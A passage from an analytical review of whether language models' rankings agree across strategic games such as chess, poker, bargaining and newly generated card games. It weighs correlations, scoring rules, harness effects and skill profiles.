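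With only ten models, the 95% interval around the chess–poker correlation of 0.16 runs from roughly −0.52 to 0.72, so the true correlation among leading models could be strongly positive or clearly negative. Gemini 3 Pro contributes 49 of the 138 points of squared rank difference, and without it the correlation rises to 0.42. The interval around the chess–Werewolf correlation is also wide, from about −0.15 to 0.92. These data are not enough to determine whether claim 1 is true of leading models in general.

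Random error is a poor explanation for the disagreement between the chess and poker rankings. Each model played about 180,000 hands of poker, and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 to 19 big blinds per 100 hands (95% interval), while GPT-5.2 won 40 to 54. The chess ranking also barely changed when Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a second tournament in which every game began from one of 20 popular openings. The only difference among the 11 models was that the top two, both Gemini models, swapped places.

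Folding habits explain part of the difference. Two-player poker rewards playing most hands, because a player who folds gives up the compulsory bet. When the opponent opened with a raise, Gemini 3 Pro folded its big blind 44% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro may have learned a cautious style that suits tables with many players. But playing more hands is not enough, since GPT-5 mini played 90% of its hands and lost more than any other model.

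The poker ranking also depends on the scoring method. Grok 4 came third in winnings but beat only three of its nine opponents in most matches. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, and large wins over weak opponents made up for narrow losses to others. Grok 4 would have ranked lower if the ranking had counted matches won instead of chips.

### Ten games and 39 models

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (November 2026) covers ten games, 39 models from four companies and 147,015 matches. Most pairs of models could play up to 40 matches in each game, with higher limits in Four in a Row, bargaining and poker. The scheduling software stopped a pairing once it was clear which model was better. In the bargaining game, two players divide books, hats and basketballs, each knowing only what the items are worth to itself. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. In the two team games, Word Association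 and Coin Game, each model partners with a copy of itself.

Chess and checkers look like the easiest test for claim 1, since both are two-player board games in which nothing is hidden. The correlation between the two games, calculated from the published ratings of all 39 models, is 0.66, with a rough interval of 0.44 to 0.81. The relation is clearly positive, but some models rank very differently in the two games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is 26th in chess and 6th in checkers, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is 13th in chess and 27th in checkers.

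The direct matches between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 follow the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol won all eight chess games, and Claude Opus 5 won all four checkers games. In the other three board games, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, Claude Opus 5 won 50 matches, drew one and lost 13. The two models had almost the same combined rating, 247 and 243, in the study's first release.

Comparing more games fairly requires the same models in each, and 26 of the 39 played all ten. The poker data end in early October, so several of the newest models are missing from this group. These are the rank correlations among six of the games, calculated from the published ratings of those 26 models:

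| | Chess | Checkers | Dark Hex | Word Association | Bargaining | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Checkers | 0.61 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Dark Hex | 0.82 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Word Association | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Bargaining | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Poker | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1 |

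All 45 correlations among the ten games are positive. They range from 0.18 (poker and Coin Game) to 0.82 (chess and Dark Hex) and average 0.56.

Model rankings do not reliably agree more between games with similar rules. Chess correlates more strongly with the clue-giving game Word Association than with checkers. Without poker, the average correlation is 0.66 among the five board games with no hidden information, 0.62 among the other four games, and 0.61 between the two groups. Unlike the invented games used to explain factor analysis, these games do not split into a board-game group and a social group.

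The results also bear on claim 2, that one factor explains most of the correlation. Because the average correlation among the ten games is 0.56, the largest principal component of the rankings must account for at least 61% of their variance, about as much as the general factor does in studies of ordinary benchmarks. Twenty-six models are too few to rule out a second factor, and poker plausibly needs one.

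### Why poker stands apart

Poker's average correlation with the other nine games is 0.31. Luck is not the main reason the correlation is this low, because random error makes up only a small part of the variance in poker ratings. A typical rating has a standard error of about 7 points, while the ratings have a standard deviation of about 60 points even without the model in last place.

Much of the disagreement between the chess and poker rankings comes from two Google models rather than from a general lack of agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash rank 7th and 6th of 39 models in chess but are the bottom two of 28 in poker. Without them, the correlation between chess and poker rises from 0.34 to 0.60. Dropping models after seeing the results inflates a correlation, so 0.60 is not a better estimate of the true correlation than 0.34.

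The exceptions resemble Gemini 3 Pro's result in the September study, but Google's later models do not share its weakness at poker. Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash rank 8th, 4th and 9th in poker among the 26 models. A poker-specific habit, such as folding too often, would explain why such strong chess players failed at poker and why the problem disappeared within a few releases, while a broad lack of strategic ability would explain neither.

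Gemini 4 Carbon is a similar exception, ranking first in chess but last in Dots and Boxes. Leaving it out raises the correlation between the two games from 0.43 to 0.55. Carbon used about 46,000 tokens per turn in Dots and Boxes, more than twice as many as any other model, so it may have had trouble finishing its turns.

### Developers, generations and software

Many of the reversals follow the company that made the model. These are the average ranks of each company's models among the 26, where 13.5 is the average for all models:

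| Developer | Models | Chess | Checkers | Bargaining | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 13.7 | 8.9 |
| Google | 6 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 11.7 | 15.3 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 22.7 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 16.5 |
| xAI | 4 | 16.3 | 23.5 | 9.3 | 17.8 |

Google's models are strongest in chess and xAI's in bargaining. Anthropic's do much better in checkers than in chess, and xAI's do the opposite. Companies may differ in how much chess they include in their training data, but the ratings are not enough to confirm this. Because models from one company share strengths and weaknesses, the uncertainty in these correlations is larger than the usual formulas give.

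Mixing old and new models could produce the positive correlations by itself, as described earlier. The study's history allows a partial check, because 23 of the models were in its first release and 16 newer ones joined later:

| Group | Chess and checkers | Chess and bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| First release (23 models) | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Later arrivals (16 models) | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| All 39 models | 0.66 | 0.62 |

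The correlations remain positive within each group, so the gap between generations does not explain them entirely. The gap may account for some of the agreement, since the correlations are lower among the older models than in the full pool. Both groups still contain large and small models. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are among the cheapest models to run, rank last and second to last among the newer models in both chess and bargaining.

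The harness affects rankings too. The researchers re-ran eight of the original 23 models with an updated harness, and those eight gained between 21 and 101 points on the combined leaderboard. The other 15 moved by between −27 and +19 points. Among all 23 models, 34 of the 253 pairs switched order, compared with 2 of the 105 pairs among the other 15. Problems with the harness may therefore explain part of the agreement between games.

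### Social games among smaller models

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 games of cooperation, bargaining, bluffing and deduction. Three came from OpenAI, and the other seven were open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The strongest, GPT-5 mini, is 36th of 39 on Game Arena's combined leaderboard, so this pool is much weaker than the ones above.

The researchers rated the models on 18 competitive games from five families. Six are hidden-role games, such as Werewolves and Spyfall, in which some players conceal which side they are on. The rest are bluffing games, economic games, social strategy games about alliances, and simple matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side makes a single choice and those choices determine each player's payoff.

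The ranking from hidden-role games alone correlates at 0.96 with the overall ranking, partly because those games supplied 43% of the matches behind the overall ranking. Comparing game families directly avoids this overlap. The hidden-role ranking correlates at 0.88 with the social strategy ranking. Its correlation, calculated from the published family ratings, is 0.44 with matrix games, 0.37 with bluffing games and 0.14 with economic games.

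The ranking from the economic games has almost no correlation with the overall ranking (0.04). The economic games are a bargaining game and Bohnanza, a card game about trading. GPT-5 mini came first, as it did in all five families of games, but the order below it changed almost completely. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and the weakest overall, came second.

Much of that order is uncertain. The two economic games clearly separated GPT-5 mini from each of the other nine models but did not separate any of those nine, which were all within 64 Elo points of one another. Comparing random halves of the matches gave the economic ranking a reliability of 0.68, against 0.89 or more for the hidden-role, bluffing and matrix games. Correcting the 0.14 correlation for this noise raises it only to about 0.18, so noise probably doesn't fully explain why it is low. With ten models, however, the interval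 around the correlation is as wide as in the September Game Arena study.

Scoring rules can also change model rankings for reasons that have little to do with skill. In the bluffing game Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants try to get goods past an inspector, who can search a bag or accept a bribe to let it through. When a merchant offered a bribe, the bag held contraband 85% of the time. GPT-5 mini searched only 20% of those bags and GPT-4o 29%, while Qwen3-1.7B searched 84% and came first.

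Accepting a bribe earned the inspector 3.96 gold on average, against 3.16 for a search. But a smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold relative to the inspector, and the game ranks players by how much gold they have. By accepting bribes, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o earned more gold but lost ground to their rivals. A model that tries to maximise its own earnings will rank lower under this rule than one that tries to stay ahead of the others, even if both reason equally well. We can't tell whether Qwen3-1.7B understood this or just tended to search.

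### How strong the agreement is

Claim 1 holds for the ten Game Arena games and the broad pool of models that played them. An average correlation of 0.56 means that a model that is better than another at one game will also be better at a second game about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the games were unrelated. The figure is about 80% for chess and Dark Hex and about 60% for chess and poker. A rating in one game is therefore useful evidence about performance in another, but it can't replace testing the second game.

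The evidence that rankings agree is much weaker for narrower pools of models. The September study covers only leading models, and its chess and poker rankings agree far less than those in the November study, although its wide interval includes the November figure. Correlations weaken when the models in a pool are close in strength, so someone choosing between the best few models should expect chess results to predict poker or bargaining results less well than the 39-model figures suggest.

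General capability alone could also produce a positive correlation between games. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) compared models' game scores with their results on 20 ordinary benchmarks and found positive correlations. Scores on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, were strongly related to scores on mathematics and coding tests. In He and colleagues' study, ratings in hidden-role games, which agreed best with the overall ranking, correlated at 0.81 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning that involves no opponents. Economic ratings correlated at −0.05 with the same test.

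## A test on newly generated games

Language models are trained on text about chess, poker and bargaining, so a model's rank at any of them depends partly on how much of its training data covered that game. Shadarevian and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using computer-generated games. Their study is the most direct test of three claims: that one factor explains most of the correlation between strategic tasks (claim 2), that this factor is more than general capability (claim 3), and that a score predicts performance outside the test (claim 4).

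### How the games are made

The generator builds two-player card games from a library of modules, such as dealing, betting, auctions, and peeking at or stealing a card. A seed number determines which modules a game uses, how they connect and other details. Each module has an English description, and the software joins these into a rulebook that every model reads before playing. The researchers tried 12,351 seeds and kept 2,000, rejecting games that ran too long, heavily favoured one seat or contained phases that players rarely reached. From the 2,000, they picked 50 games that differed widely in complexity.

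Nobody had played these games before, so no model can have memorised good moves for them. A model can still apply general knowledge of betting, such as when to bluff, and the simplest games resemble Kuhn poker, a three-card textbook game.

Seed 4643 is one of the harder games. The eight-card deck has the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. Alice and Bob each start with ten chips, put three into the pot and receive three cards. Players whose cards match certain suit patterns secretly see one of the opponent's cards. The first betting round allows bets of any size. Before the second, each player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip, and each draws one more card. After the betting, some hands lead to extra moves, such as swapping a random card with the opponent. The player with the higher total then takes the pot.

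Poker habits help little in this game because the scoring is unusual. A ten counts 10, a jack 11, a queen 12 and a king 13, but each king loses 3 points and a pair of jacks gains 3. So a king is worth the same as a ten, and two jacks (25) are worth more than two queens (24).

The researchers measured each game's complexity in five ways, by simulation and without any language models:

| Measure | What it captures |
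|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations players can reach |
| Temporal contingency | How much the merits of an action depend on hidden cards and later play |
| Opponent dependence | How much the gap between actions changes with the opponent's strategy |
| Precision | How much a player loses by choosing an option close to the best one |
| Information | How much a player loses by ignoring their own cards |

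Temporal contingency matters most for the results. To compute it, the software takes a decision, tries every available action under the same 360 combinations of hidden cards, opponents and later moves, and records how many chips the player ends up ahead. The variance of these results has three parts:

V_total = V_a + V_c + V_a×c

V_a is the part of V_total that arises because some actions are better on average. V_c is the part that arises because some futures are better whatever the player does. V_a×c is the part that arises because the gap between actions changes from one future to another. Temporal contingency is V_a×c divided by V_total, averaged over decisions.

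This is not a pure measure of planning, because a game can get the maximum score of 1 even when planning cannot help. Suppose a player bets one chip on an unseen coin. The average payoff is zero for either bet and for either result of the coin, so V_a and V_c are both zero and the game scores 1.

### The tournament

Twelve models, from Meta's Llama 3.3 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, played 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal, and models had no memory of earlier matches. Opponents played each deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so neither gained from the luck of the cards. Each model made about 2.4 decisions per match on average.

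Ratings are in chips per game, and the gap between two models' ratings is the predicted winning margin. GPT-6 Astra has the highest rating, +0.72, and Llama 3.3 the lowest, −2.56, so the predicted margin between them is 3.28 chips per game. Astra actually won by 3.20. The next three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are rated +0.63 or +0.64, and their margins of error overlap with Astra's, so the order at the top is uncertain. Llama is last by about two chips per game.

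Removing any one game barely changes the ranking. On average, about 98% of pairs of models stay in the same order, and no model moves more than three places. Rankings from random sets of 12 games have a median rank correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, although one set in twenty falls below 0.78. These checks are fairly lenient because each smaller set is part of the 50 games it is compared with.

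The scoring rule affected the ranking more than the choice of games did. Counting wins instead of chips produced a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.77, because some models win often but by small margins. Errors in the rulebooks mattered less. Of the 50 rulebooks, 34 left out or misstated some detail, but when the researchers reran the four games most likely to be affected, no model moved more than one rank.

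### Exact solutions, known opponents and longer thinking

In a zero-sum game, no opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average. Shadarevian and colleagues computed such a strategy for 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against it. The five strongest broke even, the best possible result, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95% interval −0.24 to 0.28). The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

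They also checked 66,306 tournament decisions to see whether another action would have been better against equilibrium play. In the easiest third of the games, the strongest models chose a best action 98% of the time and the weakest 89%. In the hardest third, the figures were 93% and 69%. GPT-6 Astra chose a best action 99.1% of the time overall. The leading models play the easy games almost perfectly, so only hard games can show differences between them. But most hard games were too large to solve, and the figures for the hardest third come from only two games.

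Near-perfect play can still lose to particular opponents. In seed 4968, a game with a jack, a queen and a king, both players know who holds the queen, so a player who bets against the queen must hold the jack or the king. In equilibrium, that player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack nine times in 13. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama 3.3, which called every time, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. Astra's rating in this game is −0.95. A player who knew that Llama never folds would not have bluffed, but players cannot learn this from a single deal.

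To separate working out a good reply from guessing the opponent's strategy, the researchers had three models write complete strategy programs for 20 games. Other models then played against these programs, and only some of them could read the program they faced. On the same deals, the models that could read it scored 0.72 more chips per game than those that could not (95% interval 0.19 to 1.30).

For five of the games, the researchers could compute the best possible reply to each program, and they scored play from 0 (worst reply) to 1 (best reply). GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when it could read the program and 0.81 when it could not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71, and Llama 3.3 scored 0.53 either way. Scores above 1 are due to sampling error. The two stronger models could calculate the right reply to a known strategy and did worse only when they had to guess the strategy, while Llama could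 not work out the right reply even when it could read the program.

Tournament ratings also predicted results against the programs. On average, a model rated one chip higher scored about 1.1 more chips per game when it could read the program and 0.9 more when it could not. The ratings therefore measure more than how well language models do against one another.

The evidence on longer thinking is weaker. The researchers ran four models at low and high reasoning effort on identical deals, 260 pairs in all. All four models won more chips at high effort, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips per game, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was clearly above zero, and that gain rests on three games.

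Another language model scored the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves. Models that reasoned more about their own cards won more in games where those cards matter most, and the same was true of planning ahead in games with high temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent had no such link with winnings. These associations don't show that the reasoning caused the wins, since a model may write more about its cards when the cards decide the result.

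### One factor within the family

If the 50 games measure one trait, a model's advantage should be similar in all of them. After correction for noise, average strength has a variance of 0.76 across the twelve models. The model-by-game interaction, which is how much models' strengths shift from game to game, has a variance of 0.26, about a third as much. Without Llama 3.3, that ratio rises to about two-thirds, with a wide interval of 0.14 to 1.31.

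With Llama included, the interaction is 0.34 times the main effect, so the expected correlation between two of the games is 1/(1 + 0.34), or 0.75. Without Llama, the ratio is 0.65 and the expected correlation falls to 1/(1 + 0.65), or 0.61. Even within this one family of card games, the other eleven models' results in one game only moderately predict their results in another.

The researchers also ran a parallel analysis and kept one factor. It accounts for 38% of the standardised variance, compared with a 95th percentile of 33% for noise alone. A second factor accounts for 16%, below its threshold of 18%. Because the analysis first subtracted each model's average strength, the 38% is a share of the variation in how much better or worse a model does in particular games than its own average. It is not the share explained by general strategic skill.

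A single trait could still produce this factor if some games separate models more sharply than others, as suggested earlier for chess. If model m has ability θ_m and game g has scale a_g, the model's strength in that game is a_g·θ_m. Subtracting the model's average strength over all games leaves (a_g − ā)·θ_m, where ā is the average scale, so these remainders form exactly one factor. The data fit this account, since the factor is strongest in games with high temporal contingency (a correlation of 0.73), and strong models also beat weak ones by more in these games. The gap between the six best models and the three worst is 1.89 chips larger in the third of games with the highest temporal contingency than in the third with the lowest.

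That supports claim 2 within this family of games, although the researchers acknowledge that the test could miss weaker factors.

### Predicting play on new games

Claim 4 needs evidence from games outside the original 50. The researchers first drew ten new games from the same generator and recorded their predictions before any model played. The predicted and actual rankings of ten models correlated at 0.96 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.99). On ten generated card games with no betting, the models' ranking correlated with the original ranking at 0.83.

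They then built six games outside the betting family and tested ten models on each:

| Game | What players do | Correlation with the 50-game ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Pursue secret objectives with cards, then accuse each other | 0.88 |
| Market Salad | Draft cards, one rank of which is poison | 0.66 |
| Declare Race | Choose when to end the game with a claim the opponent can challenge | 0.84 |
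| Board game | Move pieces on a partly hidden board with secret goals | 0.79 |
| Market | Compete as sellers over several rounds | 0.78 |
| Bargaining | Negotiate a four-part contract, each knowing only their own values | 0.82 |

When the researchers averaged each model's results over the six games, the correlation rose to 0.95, which is high given how much the games differ. The last two games are general-sum. In the negotiation, stronger models also earned more for themselves, but the total value of the deals followed the ranking less closely, with a correlation of 0.54. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals that were worse than no deal.

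The model rankings from the six games correlate less with one another than with the 50-game ranking. The correlations between pairs of games, calculated from the published ranks, range from 0.47 to 0.85 and average 0.68, or 0.58 without Llama 3.3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market game, but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because the paper lists only 30 to 36 pairs of matches for each game.

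### Holding general capability constant

All of these results could reflect general capability. To check claim 3, Shadarevian and colleagues used scores from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Among the ten models, LMArena rank correlates at 0.72 with strength on the 50 games and at 0.72 with strength on the six new games. The partial correlation between strength on the two sets of games, holding LMArena rank constant, is 0.90 (95% interval 0.34 to 1.00).

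Models that did better on the 50 games than their LMArena rank suggests, such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4, also did so on the new ones. Claude Fable 5.1 and Qwen 3.5 did worse than their rank suggests on both sets.

LMArena is an imperfect measure of general capability. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) summarises earlier criticisms, including that a single rating hides differences between tasks and that many votes are on very easy questions. The researchers used scores corrected for the length and formatting of answers, which may make them a worse measure of capability. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined a similar French site and found that controlling for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven capability benchmarks tested.

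GPT-6 Astra's rank may be wrong. It is fifth of the eleven models with scores on LMArena, but tied for first with Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. If Astra is ranked level with Fable 5.1 at the top and the other models keep their order, the partial correlation falls only from 0.90 to 0.85.

A larger error could remove it entirely. The formula gives zero if general capability accounts for only 0.72²/0.95, or about 55%, of the variance in LMArena ranks. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between ordinary benchmarks, which implies that general capability accounts for about 73% of the variance in a typical one. LMArena would therefore have to be a much worse measure of general capability than a typical benchmark. That is possible, since people's votes depend on more than correctness, but it seems more likely that the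 games share something beyond general capability. With only ten models, the interval is too wide to show how much they share.

The common ability these games measure may not be strategic skill. Every game runs on the same software, starts with a long rulebook and requires answers in the same format. The 50 rulebooks run from about 8,600 to nearly 39,000 characters. Llama 3.3 does worse in games with a large state space, and more than half of that weakness disappears after adjusting for rulebook length. A model that is unusually careful with long instructions would do well at all these games, and LMArena might not reward that skill. Testing the models on puzzles with equally long rules but no opponent would help distinguish strategic skill from care with long instructions.

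### Why existing games agree less

The average correlation between two of Game Arena's ten games is 0.56, and the chess and poker rankings of leading models barely agree. These figures look inconsistent with 0.95, but they measure different things. The 0.95 compares an average over 50 games with an average over six. Averaging cancels out the particular strengths that models have in single games. If the average correlation between pairs of n games is r, the reliability of the average is:

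n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in the average that would carry over to another set of similar games. For the six new games, with r at 0.68, it is 4.08/4.40, or 0.93. For the ten Game Arena games, with r at 0.56, it is 5.60/6.04, also 0.93. Both results are consistent with any two games correlating moderately and an average over many games giving a stable ranking. Most of the apparent contradiction disappears when single games are compared with single games.

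The pools of models also differ. The study of generated games included Llama 3.3, which is so far behind the other models that it raises almost every correlation. Without it, the agreement between pairs of the six new games is 0.58, close to Game Arena's figure. The September Game Arena study included only leading models, which makes low correlations more likely.

Game Arena's games also vary more in format than the generated games do. In the generated games, a match is one deal between two players with no memory. In Game Arena's poker, models play 100 hands in a row and can see every earlier hand. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reveal both players' cards after each hand so that models can learn their opponent's habits. Chess also tests whether a model can make only legal moves, and Werewolf tests conversation, so rankings will agree less than they would among games with one format.

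Familiarity with existing games may contribute as well. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that models played decently in positions like those in their training data, but in positions far from that data, models without extra reasoning chose moves no better than random. Differences in how much chess data developers train on would therefore affect chess rankings but not necessarily poker rankings.

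Familiarity does not explain every result. In an experiment described in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played disguised versions of tic-tac-toe about as well as the original. They often recognised the game from its rules, but they played no worse under disguises they rarely saw through. However, tic-tac-toe is small enough to work out from scratch, unlike chess.

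The generated games offer some evidence for the training-data explanation. Given identical prompts, pairs of models with similar overall strength chose the same action more often than other pairs, but pairs from the same company did not. In Game Arena, Google's models do best at chess and xAI's at bargaining. Company-specific strengths therefore seem to appear in games that companies could have trained on, but not in newly generated ones.

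Gemini 3.1 Pro is a clear exception to the match between the two studies. It ranks fourth of twelve in the generated betting games, close to the top, but is among the bottom two of 28 models in Game Arena's poker. The generated games are extensions of simple poker, so poker should have been one of the easiest existing games to predict from them. A good average over the generated games did not guarantee good play in a closely related game.

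## Calculation, opponent modelling and persuasion as separate skills

Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakness at poker would be less puzzling if good play depended on several skills that models have in different amounts. One candidate is calculation, which means working out the consequences of possible moves several steps ahead. Another is opponent modelling, which means inferring another player's information, aims or habits and acting on the inference. A third is persuasion, which means changing what others believe or do through communication. Most games require more than one of these skills, so a model's win rate doesn't show which one it lacks. Measuring each skill separately requires a test that holds the others constant.

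### Tests that isolate each skill

Calculation is the easiest of the three skills to isolate, because computers have solved some games. In a solved position we know what every move is worth if both sides then play perfectly. A move's regret is the value of the best available move minus the value of the move the player chose. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0, a move that turns a won position into a drawn one has a regret of 1. The opponent's habits don't affect a move's regret, since the values assume perfect replies.

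Format problems can distort even this test. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) compared a small language model's moves in a simple board game with perfect play, before and after training. The untrained model forfeited 121 of its 160 games by giving illegal or unreadable moves, so the researchers could not measure how well it calculated. The trained model never forfeited, and 77% of its moves in completed games were optimal. The gap between the two versions' ratings, 1287 and 1525, therefore reflects legal play as well as calculation.

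Opponent modelling shows up as a gain from adapting to a particular opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that included a program designed to do this. In each round, both players earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. The program considers four possible opponents: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that copies the other player's last move (tit for tat), and one that cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects.

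If the program defects once and the opponent still cooperates in the next round, the opponent must be the one that always cooperates. The program can then defect in every later round and earn 5 points a round instead of 3, a gain of 2 points a round from opponent modelling.

A player can beat a weak opponent without modelling how it plays. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, the stronger models beat a flawed search program at Nim almost every time, even when the program could have forced a win. The models only had to play correctly and wait for a mistake. Conversely, a player can calculate well and still miss an opponent's weakness. *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs* (2026) tested computed strategies for poker tournaments against a simple program that bet all its chips with only 10% of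 its hands. One strategy fell about $9,860 short of the best possible play against that program because it was not designed to exploit such habits.

A test of opponent modelling also requires some calculation, so a model that lacks either skill can fail. For example, in Shadarevian and colleagues' card games, the weakest model did not benefit from reading the opponent's program.

Written tests of theory of mind measure a narrower skill. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to new partners. Critics argue that many benchmarks measure only the literal kind. According to *SOM* (2026), researchers have not adequately explored opponent modelling by language models.

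To test persuasion, a researcher can ask listeners what they believe before and after a message. Suppose a listener puts the chance that Ann is a werewolf at 30% before Bob speaks and 60% afterwards, while a neutral remark would have raised it to 35%. Bob's message then raised the listener's estimate by 25 percentage points more than a neutral remark would have. Votes are a cruder measure, because people may vote with the majority without changing their minds. Actions can also persuade, as a bluff in poker does. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) is about inducing beliefs through planning and action.

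### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists argue that two abilities are separate if one patient has lost the first but kept the second and another patient shows the reverse, a pattern called a double dissociation. One patient alone would prove little. If someone understands speech but can barely speak, the reason may only be that speaking is harder and suffers first from any damage. A second patient who speaks fluently but understands little rules out that explanation.

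Suppose a single ability determined results at both checkers and bargaining, and more of it always helped. A model that beats another at checkers would then have more of that ability and would also win at bargaining. If the other model reliably wins at bargaining, one ability cannot explain both results.

The argument assumes that the two models try equally hard at both tasks and handle both formats equally well. A model that thinks for longer about checkers than about bargaining could produce a reversal without any difference in underlying skill. About 30% of the 741 pairs among 39 models swap places between two typical Game Arena games, so a researcher who looks for a striking contrast will find one. Even a genuine reversal shows only that the models differ in at least two ways, not what those ways are.

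*Schedule, Rank, Profile* offers such a contrast in the matches between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers also counted the tokens, or fragments of words, that each model spent on reasoning:

| Game | Opus 5 wins – draws – Sol wins | Opus 5 tokens per turn | Sol tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4–0–0 | 5,089 | 1,741 |
| Four in a Row | 8–0–2 | 11,968 | 5,731 |
| Dots and Boxes | 28–0–8 | 11,752 | 4,195 |
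| Lines of Action | 14–1–3 | 19,707 | 11,547 |
| Dark Hex | 25–0–15 | 3,553 | 1,180 |
| Coin Game | 7–26–7 | 2,591 | 855 |
| Chess | 0–0–8 | 4,802 | 4,361 |
| Poker | 82–0–118 | 844 | 1,819 |
| Bargaining | 2–12–8 | 968 | 2,043 |

Opus 5 won most of the board games, and Sol won at poker and bargaining. The poker result is unlikely to be luck, since two equal players would produce a score this lopsided only about 1% of the time. The bargaining result is weaker evidence by itself because it rests on ten decisive matches, but Sol's bargaining rating against all opponents is also 65 points higher than Opus 5's, well beyond the margins of error.

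Differences in reasoning effort are a more serious problem. In seven of the nine games, the model that reasoned for longer won. The exceptions are chess, where Opus 5 used 10% more tokens and lost every game, and Coin Game, where it used three times as many and tied. If the researchers gave both models the same amount of reasoning in every game, some of the reversals might disappear. But how long a model thinks may be part of its skill, because a model that has learned useful ways to analyse a board has more to think about.

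The chess result also doesn't fit a simple description of Opus 5 as the better calculator and Sol as the better judge of people, because Opus 5 should then have won. The contrast between the two models is good evidence that a single ability doesn't explain all nine results, but weak evidence that calculation and opponent modelling are the two abilities involved.

### Skill profiles

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* describes Opus 5 as stronger in planning, tactical and spatial reasoning, and Sol as stronger in reasoning about uncertainty, social reasoning and language. These descriptions come from skill profiles, which combine match results with expert opinion.

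Fifteen AI researchers who specialise in games or play them as enthusiasts, none of whom wrote the paper, rated from 0 to 5 how much each game requires each of the six skills. Chess averaged 4.93 for planning and 0.67 for social reasoning, while poker averaged 2.93 and 4.07. Raters skipped games they didn't know, so Lines of Action and Coin Game had only three raters each, and Dark Hex had four. Overall agreement was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but agreement on Dark Hex was 0.34.

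The software then computes each model's margin in each game, which is its average expected score against the other models minus 0.5. To score a skill, it multiplies each margin by the game's demand for that skill and averages the results over the games. If a model plays only chess and poker, with margins of +0.010 and −0.004, its planning score is (0.010 × 4.93 − 0.004 × 2.93)/2, or 0.019, and its social score is (0.010 × 0.67 − 0.004 × 4.07)/2, or −0.005. The margins are this small because the software shrinks the ratings that go into the profiles.

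Finally, the software rescales each skill so that the best model in the pool gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A model's profile therefore depends on which other models are in the pool. Adding a stronger planner lowers the other models' planning scores even though they play as before. A 0 for social reasoning means the model came last among the 39 models, though it may still have some social ability.

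The six scores in a profile also overlap, so they contain less information than six independent measurements would. Correlations calculated from the published ratings are 0.85 to 0.92 among the games' demands for planning, tactical reasoning and spatial reasoning, 0.92 between their demands for uncertainty and social reasoning, and −0.88 between planning and social reasoning. Results from ten games with this pattern can't distinguish a model that plans well from one that reads boards well. Saying that Opus 5 is stronger in planning, tactical and spatial reasoning is therefore little more than saying that it does well at most board games.

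Another weakness is that a model's language score can come mostly from games that need little language. Only Word Association depends heavily on language, with a demand of 4.56, and Opus 5 has no rating for it in the November data. Because the profile averages over the games a model has played, the language score of Opus 5 comes almost entirely from bargaining and poker, which the experts rated at 1.14 and 0.80 for language. The profiles usefully summarise which games a model is good at, but they assume that the experts identified the skills correctly, so they cannot test whether those skills are separate.

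### Werewolf roles

Werewolf comes closer to a direct test, because each role uses persuasion differently. A werewolf has to deceive the other players. The Seer, who secretly learns one player's role each night, has to convince others of these roles without becoming the werewolves' next victim. The remaining villagers mostly have to judge who is lying.

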